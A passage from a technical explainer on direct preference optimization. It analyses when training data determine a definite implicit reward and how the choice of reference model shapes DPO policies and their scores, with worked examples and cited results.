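Correcting a score for length or style makes sense only if training determines a definite score. This requires comparisons that link the answers, labels that keep the reward gaps between answers finite, and a model that can express the reward behind the labels. If two sources determined the labels, those sources must also overlap. Training gives every answer an implicit reward even when these conditions fail, so a developer has to check them.

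### Answers that no comparison links

DPO's loss depends only on differences between two answers to the same prompt. Suppose that, in the three-answer example, judges compare A with B many times and never see C. Their labels set B's margin over A at 1. With a beta of 1, the policy meets that requirement whenever it makes B 1.36 times as probable as A, however much probability it gives C. These three policies have exactly the same loss:

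| Policy's probability of C | Implicit reward of A | Implicit reward of B | Implicit reward of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.36 | 0.64 | −2.30 |
| 0.10 | −0.45 | 0.55 | 0 |
| 0.90 | −2.65 | −1.65 | 2.20 |

The labels therefore allow C to rank last, in the middle or first. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example, where the data cover only two of three answers and infinitely many policies fit equally well. More generally, suppose we draw the answers to a prompt as points and join any two that someone has compared. If a path connects every answer to every other, the labels can determine all the gaps in reward. Each group of answers cut off from the rest adds an offset that the labels can't determine.

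*C2-DPO* (2025) describes the smallest case, in which a single pair gives one equation for two unknown probabilities. Infinitely many policies are then optimal, including some that give both answers almost no probability. Real datasets consist largely of such pairs, because they often contain only one comparison per prompt. A language model computes all its scores with the same parameters, so an answer that nobody compared gets its score by generalization from other prompts. That score may be good, but no label on this prompt supports it. Training twice with the data in a different order can expose the problem if the ranking of the unlinked answers changes. If the ranking stays the same, that is only weak evidence that the data determine it, because both runs start from the same reference.

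*Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) traces this freedom to a regularizing term that DPO includes only in a simplified form. With the complete term, all unlabelled and tied answers have the same ratio of policy to reference probability, and the ratios for labelled answers rise or fall from that baseline. C's score would then be set by convention, and C would look average because nobody had judged it. The complete term covers every possible answer, so the paper's method has to approximate it.

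### Answers that always win

The data can fail to determine even the reward margin between two compared answers. DPO's loss on a pair with margin $m$ is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, which is 0.31 at a margin of 1, 0.007 at 5 and 0.00005 at 10. If no label contradicts the preference, every increase in the margin lowers the loss, so no finite margin fits best, a problem statisticians call separation.

The labels for a pair of answers can be unanimous even when people disagree about which answer is better. If 80 per cent of people prefer one answer, three labels will all agree 52 per cent of the time, and a pair with only one label is always unanimous. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (2024) points out that DPO can push the fitted probability towards 1 even when people are evenly split.

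Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that beta cannot prevent this. An infinite reward gap outweighs any finite penalty, so the optimal policy gives the losing answer zero probability at every beta. In one test, they trained a policy over three answers on a dataset that contained each pair once, with labels consistent with a single ranking. After 18,000 updates, DPO had moved essentially all the probability to the top answer at every beta they tried.

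Beta affects how far the policy has to move from the reference to reach a given margin. At a beta of 0.1, a margin of 1 multiplies the odds by about 22,000. A margin of 4.6, which predicts that 99 per cent of people agree, multiplies them by about 10²⁰. Training normally stops long before the margins become extreme. For pairs with a single label, the final margin therefore depends heavily on the learning rate and the number of epochs, and a margin twice as large does not necessarily mean a stronger preference.

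In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025) analyze the combination of separation and missing links. They assume that no answer appears in more than one pair and that the model can adjust each answer independently. Any policy that gives the rejected answers zero probability and the preferred answers some probability, however small, then minimizes the DPO loss. Such a policy can put nearly all its probability on answers outside the dataset. Independent adjustment is unrealistic for a language model, but Fisch and colleagues argue that a model with billions of parameters and one label per pair comes close enough for the result to be relevant in practice.

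RLHF is less exposed because it fits the reward separately. Developers regularize the explicit reward model or stop its training early, which keeps its reward gaps finite, so the KL penalty can balance them. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that this underfitting of the reward model is crucial to RLHF's stability, and that DPO loses it by skipping the reward model.

### Keeping the gaps finite

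Identity preference optimization (IPO), which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose instead, replaces the log-odds of winning with the probability of winning, which cannot exceed 1. If $h$ is the preferred answer's log-ratio minus the rejected answer's, the loss on a pair is

$$\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2,$$

where $\tau$ has the role of beta. A larger $h$ is now as bad as a smaller one. If a share $p$ of the labels on an isolated pair favours one answer, setting the derivative of the average loss to zero gives $h=(p-\tfrac12)/\tau$. With beta and $\tau$ both at 0.1, the two methods aim for these differences in log-ratio:

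| Share of labels for the answer | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 73% | 10 | 2.3 |
| 90% | 22 | 4.0 |
| 99% | 46 | 4.9 |
| 100% | No finite value | 5.0 |

In the simplest example, the reference policy gives two answers equal probability, and everyone prefers the first. IPO's policy gives the first answer a probability of $\sigma(0.5/\tau)$, which is 62 per cent when $\tau$ is 1 and over 99 per cent when $\tau$ is 0.1. DPO's policy gives it 100 per cent for any $\tau$.

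IPO scores must be read differently from DPO scores. For a unanimous pair, $\tau h$ is 0.5, and putting that margin into the Bradley-Terry formula would wrongly predict that 38 per cent of people prefer the other answer. With one label per pair, IPO scores are also no better than DPO scores as a measure of preference strength, because every pair has the same target. That target is relative to the reference, so the policy itself may still favour the rejected answer if the reference favoured it by more than $1/(2\tau)$, as *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) notes.

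When several answers compete, IPO scores each by its average win rate against the answers in the data. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) uses an explicit formula for the optimum to separate the effect of the sampling from that of the reference. In the three-answer example, C's win rate exceeds B's by 0.18 if the opponents come from the reference. Swapping the frequencies of A and C among the opponents raises the difference to 0.22. The DPO margin between C and B is 1 in both cases.

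Fisch and colleagues bring the explicit reward model back. They first fit a reward $r$ to the preference data, then train the policy to reproduce its gaps by minimizing

$$\big(\Delta r-\beta h\big)^2.$$

Here $\Delta r$ is the reward model's gap between two answers, and $h$ is again the difference between their log-ratios. This is called reward distillation. The reward model supplies the target, so the pairs need no labels and a developer can add as many as the scoring budget allows. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* proves that the result is the RLHF optimum for $r$, provided $r$ is finite and the pairs cover all possible answers. The reward need not follow a Bradley-Terry model, and any finite $r$ rules out the infinite margins.

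A reward model can be wrong, so Fisch and colleagues also train the policy against a set of plausible reward models, maximizing its improvement over the reference under the least favourable one. They report that this performs similarly to earlier methods on unbiased preference data and significantly better than DPO and IPO on biased data.

After distillation, the implicit reward is an estimate of the explicit reward model's score, including that model's biases. Distillation makes the policy more stable, but someone who only needs scores could use the explicit reward model directly and avoid the error introduced by copying its scores.

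### Sources that barely overlap

When an answer's source determines its label, the log-ratio between the two sources has to be learnt from samples, and a classifier can identify the source almost perfectly while estimating the log-ratio badly. Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020) call this the density-chasm problem in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*. Suppose the true log-ratio for typical answers from the preferred source is 30. A classifier that scores them 10 has a loss of 0.00005 on each, and one that scores them 30 has a loss of about 10⁻¹³. Both almost always identify the source correctly. Only similar answers from the other source could show which score is correct, and that source produces them about 10 trillion times less often.

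In their experiments, estimates usually became unreliable once the KL divergence exceeded about 20 nats (units based on natural logarithms). They demonstrated the problem with two bell curves centred on the same point, one a million times narrower than the other. The classifier had a single parameter and could represent the true ratio exactly, but its best fit to 10,000 samples was far from that ratio. Over the range they tested, exponentially more data reduced the error only linearly.

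Whole answers easily pass 20 nats, since two sources that differ by an average of 0.1 nats per token reach that total in 200 tokens. Wang and colleagues' classifier recognised GPT-4o's answers almost perfectly, which is a warning that a score fitted to such data could have excellent ranking accuracy and still be wrong about the size of every gap. Data in which people judge answers from one model are less vulnerable, because the margin estimates the odds of a label and disagreement among people keeps those odds moderate.

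Telescoping estimation bridges the chasm with intermediate distributions. If $p_0$ and $p_m$ are the two sources, then

$$\log\frac{p_0(y)}{p_m(y)}=\sum_{k=0}^{m-1}\log\frac{p_k(y)}{p_{k+1}(y)}.$$

Rhodes and colleagues gradually turn samples from one source into samples from the other, train a classifier for each pair of neighbours, and add up the log-ratios. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) explains that the neighbours must be close enough that no step has a chasm. For discrete data, Rhodes and colleagues take some positions from one sample and the rest from another. Splicing two written answers this way would often produce nonsense, and a classifier might detect the join instead of learning the ratio. Text would probably need better intermediates, such as samples from models trained on different mixtures of the two sources.

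A poor overlap also affects averages. A developer might want the mean log-ratio over a third model's answers, for instance to compare chatbots by their average implicit reward. Amalanshu, Squires and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Expected Log Density Ratios*, prove limits that apply to every method of estimating such a mean. Let $p_0$ and $p_1$ be the distributions in the ratio, and let $p_*$ be the distribution that supplies $N$ answers. We can compute $p_0$ and $p_1$ exactly if they are language models. Even so, a 99 per cent confidence interval that is valid for every possible $p_*$ must, at least 92 per cent of the time, be no narrower than

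$$\frac{\mathrm{KL}(p_0\|p_1)+\mathrm{KL}(p_1\|p_0)}{N}.$$

The interval has a minimum width because rare answers can have extreme log-ratios. Suppose that a thousandth of the third model's answers came from $p_0$, or instead from $p_1$. A sample of 1,000 answers would include none of them more than a third of the time, yet the mean log-ratios in the two cases differ by exactly the minimum width. With a divergence of 50 nats in each direction, that width is 0.1 nats. Amalanshu and colleagues call the bound weak and warn that practical intervals may be much wider.

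If $p_0$ and $p_1$ are available only as samples, the minimum depends on how far $p_*$ is from each of them:

$$\frac{\mathrm{KL}(p_*\|p_0)+\mathrm{KL}(p_*\|p_1)}{N},$$

where $N$ is now the size of the larger sample. The limit is therefore worst when the answers to be scored resemble neither source. Amalanshu and colleagues propose routing the chain of intermediate distributions through $p_*$, so that the estimator sees the relevant samples during training. This usually reduced the average error in tests on images, simulated control tasks and numerical summaries of encyclopaedia articles, with some exceptions. A score for a new chatbot's answers would likewise be safer if the fitting data included answers of that kind.

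### A ratio with an upper limit

DDRO, which estimates the ratio of non-preferred to preferred answers, can fail more abruptly. Its target grows without limit wherever the preferred distribution approaches zero and the non-preferred one does not. Takahashi and colleagues consider this likely, since good and bad answers tend to be different texts. Their alternative, relative density ratio optimization (RDRO), keeps DDRO's assumption that the reference is a mixture of the two distributions, and estimates

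$$r(y)=\frac{p^{+}(y)}{t\,p^{+}(y)+(1-t)\,p^{-}(y)},$$

where $t$ is the share of answers that annotators prefer. The denominator always contains $t\,p^{+}$, so the ratio cannot exceed $1/t$.

By Bayes' rule, $t$ times this ratio is the answer's approval rate, the probability that an annotator marks it as preferred. The log-ratio is therefore the log of the approval rate plus a constant. Going from 50 to 100 per cent approval adds 0.69 to the log-ratio, while going from 99 to 100 per cent adds 0.01. RDRO therefore puts an upper limit on the log-ratio but no lower limit, and the log-ratio goes to minus infinity for an answer that nobody approves.

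The limit also improves the theoretical guarantee. DDRO's error bound contains $1/m_+^2$, where $m_+$ is the smallest probability that the preferred distribution gives to any answer it can produce. For a 200-token answer with a probability of 0.5 per token, that factor exceeds 10¹²⁰, while RDRO's bound has no such factor. But both bounds concern the squared error in an answer's probability. For any long answer, that error is tiny even if the policy is wrong by a factor of a million, so the bounds give little assurance about the log-ratio that a developer would use as a score.

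Takahashi and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with RDRO and DDRO on data where each prompt had either a preferred or a non-preferred answer, but not both. RDRO's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval was 17.3 per cent, against 15.7 for DDRO, and the policy trained with DDRO moved much further from the reference. When every prompt had both kinds of answer, the two methods did about equally well.

### Rewards that the model cannot express

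More data can cure separation and a shortage of links, but not a model that is unable to represent the reward. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show what happens with unlimited, error-free Bradley-Terry labels. Among the rewards that the model can express, DPO finds the one that minimizes

$$\sum_{i,j} n_{ij}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{ij}\,\|\,\hat P_{ij}\big),$$

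where $n_{ij}$ is the number of comparisons between answers $i$ and $j$, $P_{ij}$ is the true probability that people prefer $i$, and $\hat P_{ij}$ is the model's prediction. If the model can express the true reward, every term can be zero and the counts don't matter. Otherwise, the counts determine which errors the fit tolerates.

Their example has three answers (best, middle and worst) with rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The reference gives each a probability of one third. The policy has one parameter, $\theta$, and gives the three answers probabilities proportional to $e^{-\theta}$, $e^{\theta}$ and 1. Apart from the prompt constant, their implicit rewards are therefore $-\beta\theta$, $\beta\theta$ and 0. To match the true rewards, the middle answer's implicit reward must be 1 higher than the worst's, which requires $\beta\theta=1$. The best answer's must also be 1 higher than the middle's, which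 requires $\beta\theta=-\tfrac12$, so no value of $\theta$ satisfies both conditions.

Gopalan and colleagues consider data dominated by comparisons of the middle answer with the worst. Solving the example for several mixtures of comparisons, with beta set to 1, shows how the result changes. The first column gives the ratio of middle–worst, best–middle and best–worst comparisons.

| Mixture of comparisons | Score of best | Score of middle | Score of worst | Policy's average reward |
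|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 : 1 | 0.43 | −0.43 | 0 | 1.17 |
| 3.65 : 1 : 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 10 : 1 : 1 | −0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Middle–worst only | −1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.85 |

The labels are equally accurate in every row. When middle–worst comparisons are ten times as common as each of the other two kinds, the score ranks the best answer last, and the policy's average reward falls below the reference's 1.00. Better coverage would not help, because the reference already gives all three answers ample probability.

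Even the first row scores the worst answer above the middle one, because this model cannot put all three answers in the right order. RLHF with the true rewards would choose $\theta=-1$, for an average reward of 1.42, and that policy's log-ratios also put the worst answer above the middle one. When the model is too restricted, the implicit reward of the best available policy differs from the reward it was optimized for.

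Gopalan and colleagues propose a repair, AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable offset to the implicit reward of each training answer inside the loss. A penalty confines the offsets to combinations that, to a first approximation, would not change the policy RLHF produces. In the example, AuxDPO can add 1.5 to both the best and the middle answer. With $\beta\theta=-\tfrac12$, their totals equal the true rewards, 2 and 1, so the fit is exact for every mixture of comparisons. At a beta of 1, the policy's average reward is then 1.20.

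The approximation is accurate only when beta is large enough to keep the policy close to the reference, and at a beta of 1 AuxDPO already moves the policy only half as far as RLHF does. The offsets exist only for the training answers, so a new answer's score is the log-ratio alone, which in this example still ranks the worst answer above the middle one. AuxDPO can therefore improve the policy without making its implicit reward a correct score.

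For language models, the evidence is indirect. Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on the UltraFeedback preference data and tested it on the multiple-choice questions of MMLU-Pro. Accuracy was 25.4 per cent before training, 27.1 after DPO, 31.7 after IPO and 39.3 after AuxDPO. This comparison cannot rule out that the offsets also helped by absorbing mislabelled pairs.

### Judges who are noisier on some prompts

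DPO's model of the judges can be too simple as well. It assumes that their choices are equally noisy on every prompt, whereas vague or difficult prompts probably produce more erratic choices. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* allows the noise to vary by dividing the reward gap by a scale $q(x)$:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{q(x)}\right).$$

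Annotators prefer the better response 73 per cent of the time whether the quality gap and the noise scale are both 1 or both 2. Binary labels determine only the ratio of gap to scale, however many there are. A margin of 2 on one prompt and 1 on another therefore doesn't show that the difference in quality is larger on the first, because annotators may have been more consistent there.

Ratings of how strongly annotators prefer an answer can add the missing information. The paper converts each rating into a required margin and proposes two losses. One divides the reward gap by the scale before subtracting the margin, so noisier prompts need a larger gap. The other subtracts the margin before dividing, which leaves the required gap unchanged and makes the loss less sensitive on noisier prompts.

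For the second loss, the paper proves that known margins determine the scale unless each answer can be given a fixed number so that the required margin of every comparison is the difference between its two answers' numbers. Suppose that B must beat A by 1, C must beat B by 1, and C must beat A by 2. Giving A, B and C the numbers 0, 1 and 2 reproduces all three margins, so the scale remains unknown. If C must instead beat A by 3, no such numbers exist. Adding the loss's inputs for the first two comparisons and subtracting the third then cancels the unknown rewards and leaves $1/q$. A single comparison can never determine the scale, and most prompts in the paper's data have only one distinct pair.

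The theorem also assumes that the inputs to the loss are known, but strength ratings don't provide them. In practice, the method pools information across prompts. It trains five preliminary policies, each without a fifth of the prompts, and computes each policy's margins on the prompts it has not seen. A small network then predicts a scale between 0.5 and 2 from features of the prompt. According to the paper, this scale may reflect errors in the preliminary policies as well as disagreement among annotators.

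With length normalisation, the second loss raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval to 21.6 per cent, compared with 16.4 per cent for DPO. This version changes the margins, the scale and the treatment of length together, so the gain cannot be attributed to the noise scale alone.

### A checklist for the data

| What must hold | What to do | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
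| Comparisons link the answers | Join the compared answers on each prompt and count the separate groups | Unlinked answers change places between training runs |
| Labels keep the gaps finite | Collect several labels for a sample of pairs | Margins keep growing while ranking accuracy on new pairs stays flat |
| Sources overlap, if they decided the labels | Train a classifier to identify the source | The classifier is almost never wrong |
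| The model can express the reward | Retrain with some kinds of comparison weighted more heavily | The order of the answers changes |
| Judges are equally noisy across prompts | Ask the same people again about pairs with similar strength ratings | People change their minds much more often on some prompts |

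## Choosing the reference model

Preference labels don't determine the reference model, even when the dataset passes all of these checks. Developers usually choose the checkpoint where training starts. With an ideal fit, a different reference model would change the policy but not the differences in reward between answers. In real training, the choice also affects how much weight each example gets and how far the rewards have moved by the time training stops.

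### The same rewards with different policies

Under an ideal fit, the labels determine the difference between two answers' implicit rewards. If we change the reference, the policy must also change to keep that difference the same. The table varies only the reference, using the labels from the three-answer example and a beta of 1.

| Reference | Its probabilities for A, B and C | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
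| Starting checkpoint | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.28, 0.38, 0.34 |
| Model tuned on the preferred answers | 0.47, 0.37, 0.16 | 0.18, 0.38, 0.44 |
| Uniform | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.09, 0.24, 0.67 |

C's implicit reward is 1 higher than B's in every row. The second row assumes a reference model that has learnt the distribution of preferred answers exactly. Using this reference makes C more common because the preferences count twice, once in the reference and once in the labels. The uniform reference gives every answer the same probability, so the resulting policy depends only on the rewards.

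A uniform reference would be a bad choice for whole texts. Nearly all strings of tokens are nonsense that no annotator has compared, so the labels would do little to keep the policy from writing them. An ordinary language model gives such strings almost no probability, and a DPO policy trained with it as the reference does the same.

### Scoring against the wrong reference

A policy's log-ratio gives the right rewards only if the denominator is the reference used in training. The next table shows what happens when someone uses the wrong reference in the denominator, for policies trained with the checkpoint and with the uniform reference.

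| Reference in training | Reference in scoring | A | B | C | Predicted share choosing C over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | Starting checkpoint | −0.77 | 0.23 | 1.23 | 73% |
| Starting checkpoint | Uniform | −0.18 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 48% |
| Uniform | Starting checkpoint | −1.90 | −0.20 | 1.89 | 89% |

In the second row, B ranks above C even though 73 per cent of judges prefer C. Dividing by a uniform distribution leaves the answers in the order of the policy's probabilities, which still reflect how rarely the checkpoint generated C. The third row has the right order but exaggerates the gaps.

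Scoring with a substitute reference $\pi'$ adds $\beta\log(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi')$ to the score of each answer. This error raises the score of any answer that the true reference is more likely to write than the substitute is. If the two differ by 0.1 nats per token on a 200-token answer, the error at $\beta = 0.1$ is 2, which is enough to move a predicted preference from 50 to 88 per cent. Anyone who scores answers with a downloaded DPO model therefore needs the exact checkpoint that served as its reference.

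Researchers can still deliberately put a different reference model in the denominator, as Xu and colleagues did in tests after several rounds of DPO, but the score then estimates something other than the last round's preferences.

### How the reference steers training

Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-DPO*, point out that the reference enters DPO's gradient in only one place, the weight on each pair:

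$$\sigma\big(\beta\,(\ell_{\mathrm{ref}}-\ell_\theta)\big).$$

Here $\ell_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and $\ell_\theta$ are the log-odds of the preferred answer against the rejected one, under the reference and the policy respectively. If training starts from the reference, every pair begins with a weight of one half. With any other reference, a pair begins with more weight if the reference separates it better than the policy does, and with less otherwise.

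The choice of reference also determines each answer's implicit reward before training. If the reference is the starting checkpoint, every reward begins at zero and stays there unless the answer's probability changes. With any other reference, the reward begins at beta times the log-ratio of the answer's probability under the starting checkpoint to its probability under the reference. The answer may keep most of that initial reward through training, even though no preference label contributed to it. This is a good reason to use the starting checkpoint as the reference if the purpose of training is to obtain a score.

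In the most common kind of preference dataset, each prompt has one pair with one label. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) show in *Explicit Preference Optimization* that, for such data, the policies that minimize the DPO loss are the same for every reference and every beta. The reference still influences real models through the course of training, which usually starts from the reference and stops long before reaching such a policy.

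The weight on a pair can also fall before the policy ranks the pair correctly. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) call this premature satisfaction in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*. In their example, beta is 1, the reference favours the rejected answer by 3 in log-odds, and training has reduced that gap to 1 in the policy. The policy is still more likely to write the rejected answer, but the reward margin is already 2, so the weight has dropped to 0.12. Without a reference, it would be 0.73. They also checked three references based on Llama-3-8B against the UltraFeedback data. Even the best, which had already been trained on preferences with SimPO, favoured the rejected answer in about 45 per cent of pairs.

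The proposed remedy, HyPO, treats the reference as neutral on those pairs and leaves DPO unchanged on the others. Its reported average relative improvement over DPO is 41.2 per cent on tests of instruction following.

But HyPO makes the score harder to interpret, because the falling weight is also what makes DPO's margins match the log-odds of the labels. Take C and B, where the reference favours B by three to one and 73 per cent of judges prefer C. DPO converges to a margin of 1, which predicts that share. Minimizing HyPO's expected loss on the same pair gives a policy whose log-odds favour C by 0.76. The predicted share is 87 per cent if we divide by the reference, which gives a margin of 1.86, and 68 per cent if we don't. Neither matches the judges' 73 per cent, because HyPO applies the reference when B is the preferred response and drops it when C is.

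### Stronger models as references

One option is to use a better model as the reference. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2024) tests this with two 7-billion-parameter models, one from the Mistral family and the other Tulu 2, which derives from Llama 2. Both were trained on UltraFeedback, with either the model itself, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 or Llama-3-70B-Instruct as the reference. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, each at the best beta found.

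| Model in training | Before DPO | Itself as reference | Mistral Instruct as reference | Llama 3 70B as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 7.57 | 16.25 | 20.25 | 15.37 |
| Tulu 2 7B | 8.50 | 10.46 | 7.85 | 11.17 |

Each model did best with a stronger reference from its own family. For Mistral, the unrelated reference was slightly worse than using the model itself as the reference. For Tulu it was much worse, and the model's text degenerated at every beta of 0.1 or below. Liu and colleagues conclude that a stronger reference helps only if it is compatible with the model in training. With 804 test prompts, the sampling error is about a percentage point, so Tulu's gain of 0.7 points could be chance. The evidence for compatibility is mainly Mistral's gain of 4 points and Tulu's failure with the unrelated reference.

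Mistral's gain may have come partly from copying the stronger Mistral model used as its reference. That model scores 20.55 on the same test, almost exactly the trained model's score. The best beta was 1.0, a hundred times the best value when the model served as its own reference, and even a beta of 10 gave a score of 18.74. At such a high beta, a pair's weight falls to nearly zero as soon as the policy separates the two answers by slightly more than the reference does. The policy then learns to match the stronger model's separation and little more.

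The combination of Tulu and Llama 3 also shows that the two models need not share a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Each model can score the same text using its own tokens. This is enough to compute a ratio for the whole answer, but that ratio cannot be divided among tokens.

These experiments used small models from 2023 and 2024, so the beta values that worked best in them are not a reliable guide to settings for a current model.

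### References built from the preferred answers

Researchers commonly fine-tune the model on the preferred answers first, then use the result as both the starting point and the reference. Hu and colleagues did this in their experiments, following the original DPO paper. This fine-tuning gives the preferred answers a reasonable probability before preference training, so the log-ratios describe text the reference might generate. It also brings the style of whoever wrote those answers into the policy, whether or not any judge preferred that style.

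Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *IRPO*, go a step further and do without a reference model. They penalize the policy for moving away from $\pi_w$, the unknown distribution of the preferred answers, and lower the reward of answers that are common in $\pi_l$, the distribution of the rejected ones. The optimal policy is

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

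A density ratio replaces the reference, and a classifier that distinguishes preferred from rejected answers can estimate it. In the three-answer example, with both answers in each pair drawn from the checkpoint, the policy's probabilities become 0.02, 0.13 and 0.85. They count the preferences twice and no longer depend on how often the checkpoint wrote each answer.

The proof that this earns more reward than regularizing towards $\pi_w$ alone relies on the strange assumption that the original reference never gives the better of two answers more probability than the worse one. By Yuan and colleagues' count, this assumption fails for their best reference on more than half of the UltraFeedback pairs.

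On AlpacaEval 2, IRPO won 45.3 per cent of comparisons with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and DPO won 37.4, but IRPO's answers were 17 per cent longer, and adjusting for length narrowed the lead to 40.0 against 39.0. With the Mistral-7B base model, IRPO's answers were almost twice as long as DPO's, and its adjusted win rate was lower, at 12.9 per cent against 15.1. A version of IRPO that divides by answer length raised the adjusted rates to 41.3 per cent for Llama and 17.8 for Mistral. The classifier increased the time for each run from 2.0 hours to 3.7. Scoring answers with an IRPO policy would also require that classifier, and if the preferred and rejected answers came from very different sources, its estimate of the ratio would be unreliable for the reasons Rhodes and colleagues give.

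### References from an earlier round

Pan and colleagues suspect that giving every pair the same weight at the start of training wastes data. Their method, Pre-DPO, trains the model twice. The first pass is ordinary DPO or SimPO. The second starts again from the original checkpoint and runs DPO on the same data, with the model from the first pass as the reference. This reference gives more weight to pairs that the model could separate after the first pass, and less to pairs that were hard or contradictory.

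This method raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's length-adjusted win rate from 36.3 to 39.3 per cent, while a second epoch of ordinary DPO, which takes the same compute, gave 35.2 per cent. The average gain over four models and both kinds of guide was 2.5 points. Pan and colleagues also split UltraFeedback in half. A guide trained on the same half as the policy did better than one trained on the other half, but the differences of 1.0 and 0.3 points are within sampling error.

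These gains more likely come from how training weights the examples than from a change in the policy that an ideal fit would produce. Two ideal passes with betas $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ give the same policy as a single pass with a beta of $1/(1/\beta_1+1/\beta_2)$. For the Llama-3.2-3B base model, the best settings were 0.005 in the first pass and 0.05 in the second, which combine to 0.0045. That is close to the beta of the first pass alone, yet the second pass raised the win rate from 10.5 to 12.5.

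A Pre-DPO model is an awkward source of scores because its implicit rewards are measured against the guide. If the second pass only matched the guide, every implicit reward would be zero, even though the model had improved a great deal from its starting point. Pan and colleagues found that the weights on training examples were higher at the end of training than with ordinary DPO, so the model's margins over the guide were smaller than DPO's margins over its own reference.

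Other methods move the reference during training. Iterative DPO replaces it with the latest policy after each round, and trust-region DPO (TR-DPO) updates it during the run. Under an ideal fit, each round multiplies the policy by another factor of $\exp(r/\beta)$, so two rounds with $\beta = 1$ give the same policy as one round with $\beta = 0.5$. A moving reference therefore weakens the penalty for leaving the starting checkpoint, which lets the policy improve further but also lets errors accumulate. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) warns that once the reference becomes unreliable, updates can continue in a biased direction.

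After two such rounds, the margins are correct when computed by dividing by the first round's policy, but twice as large as they should be when dividing by the starting checkpoint. If the reference changed continuously, no single model is the right denominator. Pan and colleagues add that frequent updates make the weights more equal again, because the policy stays close to its latest reference.

### Several references at once

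With $K$ references, a developer can penalize a weighted average of the KL divergences to them. If the weights $\alpha_k$ sum to 1, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_k)$ equals the log-ratio of the policy to the product of the $\pi_k^{\alpha_k}$. The best policy is then

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)\prod_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k(y\mid x)^{\alpha_k},$$

so several references act like a single one, their geometric mean, and the implicit reward is the weighted average of the implicit rewards against each.

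An earlier method, multi-reference preference optimization (MRPO), approximated the objective and derived a harmonic mean instead. The two differ greatly for long answers. If one reference gives an answer $e^{20}$ times less probability than the others, the harmonic mean is practically that reference's probability divided by its weight, and the others hardly affect it. MRPO also computes new weights for each pair, based on how strongly each reference separates the two answers, so a single new answer has no weights and can't be scored on its own.

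Wu and Echarghaoui (2025), in *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs*, tested whether better weights would help. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with seven references of up to 14 billion parameters, choosing the weights by accuracy on held-out data, by recent training batches or by trial and error during the run. All of these methods beat the original weighting on SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety comparisons. But for six of the seven references, ordinary DPO with that reference alone beat every combination on SafeRLHF and all but one combination on UltraFeedback. The exception was Phi-3-Medium, the largest of the seven, which was often confidently wrong about the pairs. Several of the combined methods also failed outright on UltraFeedback's longer answers because of numerical errors.

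Wu and Echarghaoui conclude that a reference mainly keeps the text coherent, while the model learns nearly everything else from the labels. They compare anchoring to a reference with ridge regression, which pulls coefficients towards zero although nobody believes that zero is the right value. Their experiment used only 5,000 training pairs and references of similar quality, and they did not tune beta.

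Wu and Echarghaoui's test also measured something different from Liu and colleagues' tests. It checked whether the policy gave the preferred answer a higher average log-probability per token, but did not assess the text the policy wrote. Liu and colleagues found that the policy's ranking of pairs can keep improving after its writing has started to get worse, so the choice of reference may matter more for the quality of the text than Wu and Echarghaoui's test suggests.

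### Weakening or removing the reference

Cho, in *Continued musing on DPO*, a blog post, gives the reference a coefficient of its own. The margin becomes

$$\beta\,\ell_\theta-\gamma\,\ell_{\mathrm{ref}},$$

where $\ell_\theta$ and $\ell_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are again the policy's and the reference's log-odds of the preferred answer against the rejected one. DPO is the case in which gamma equals beta. The reason for separating them is that two references can rank all answers identically while one is much more confident than the other. DPO treats these as very different references, although only the confidence differs. An adjustable gamma can correct for that.

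Under an ideal fit, the policy is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\gamma/\beta}\exp(r/\beta)$. With $\beta=1$ and $\gamma=0.5$, the exponent on the reference is 0.5, and the policy gives the three answers probabilities of 0.17, 0.32 and 0.51, between the results for the checkpoint and the uniform reference. The matching score is $\beta\log\pi_\theta-\gamma\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Using the ordinary implicit reward here would repeat the error of scoring against the wrong reference.

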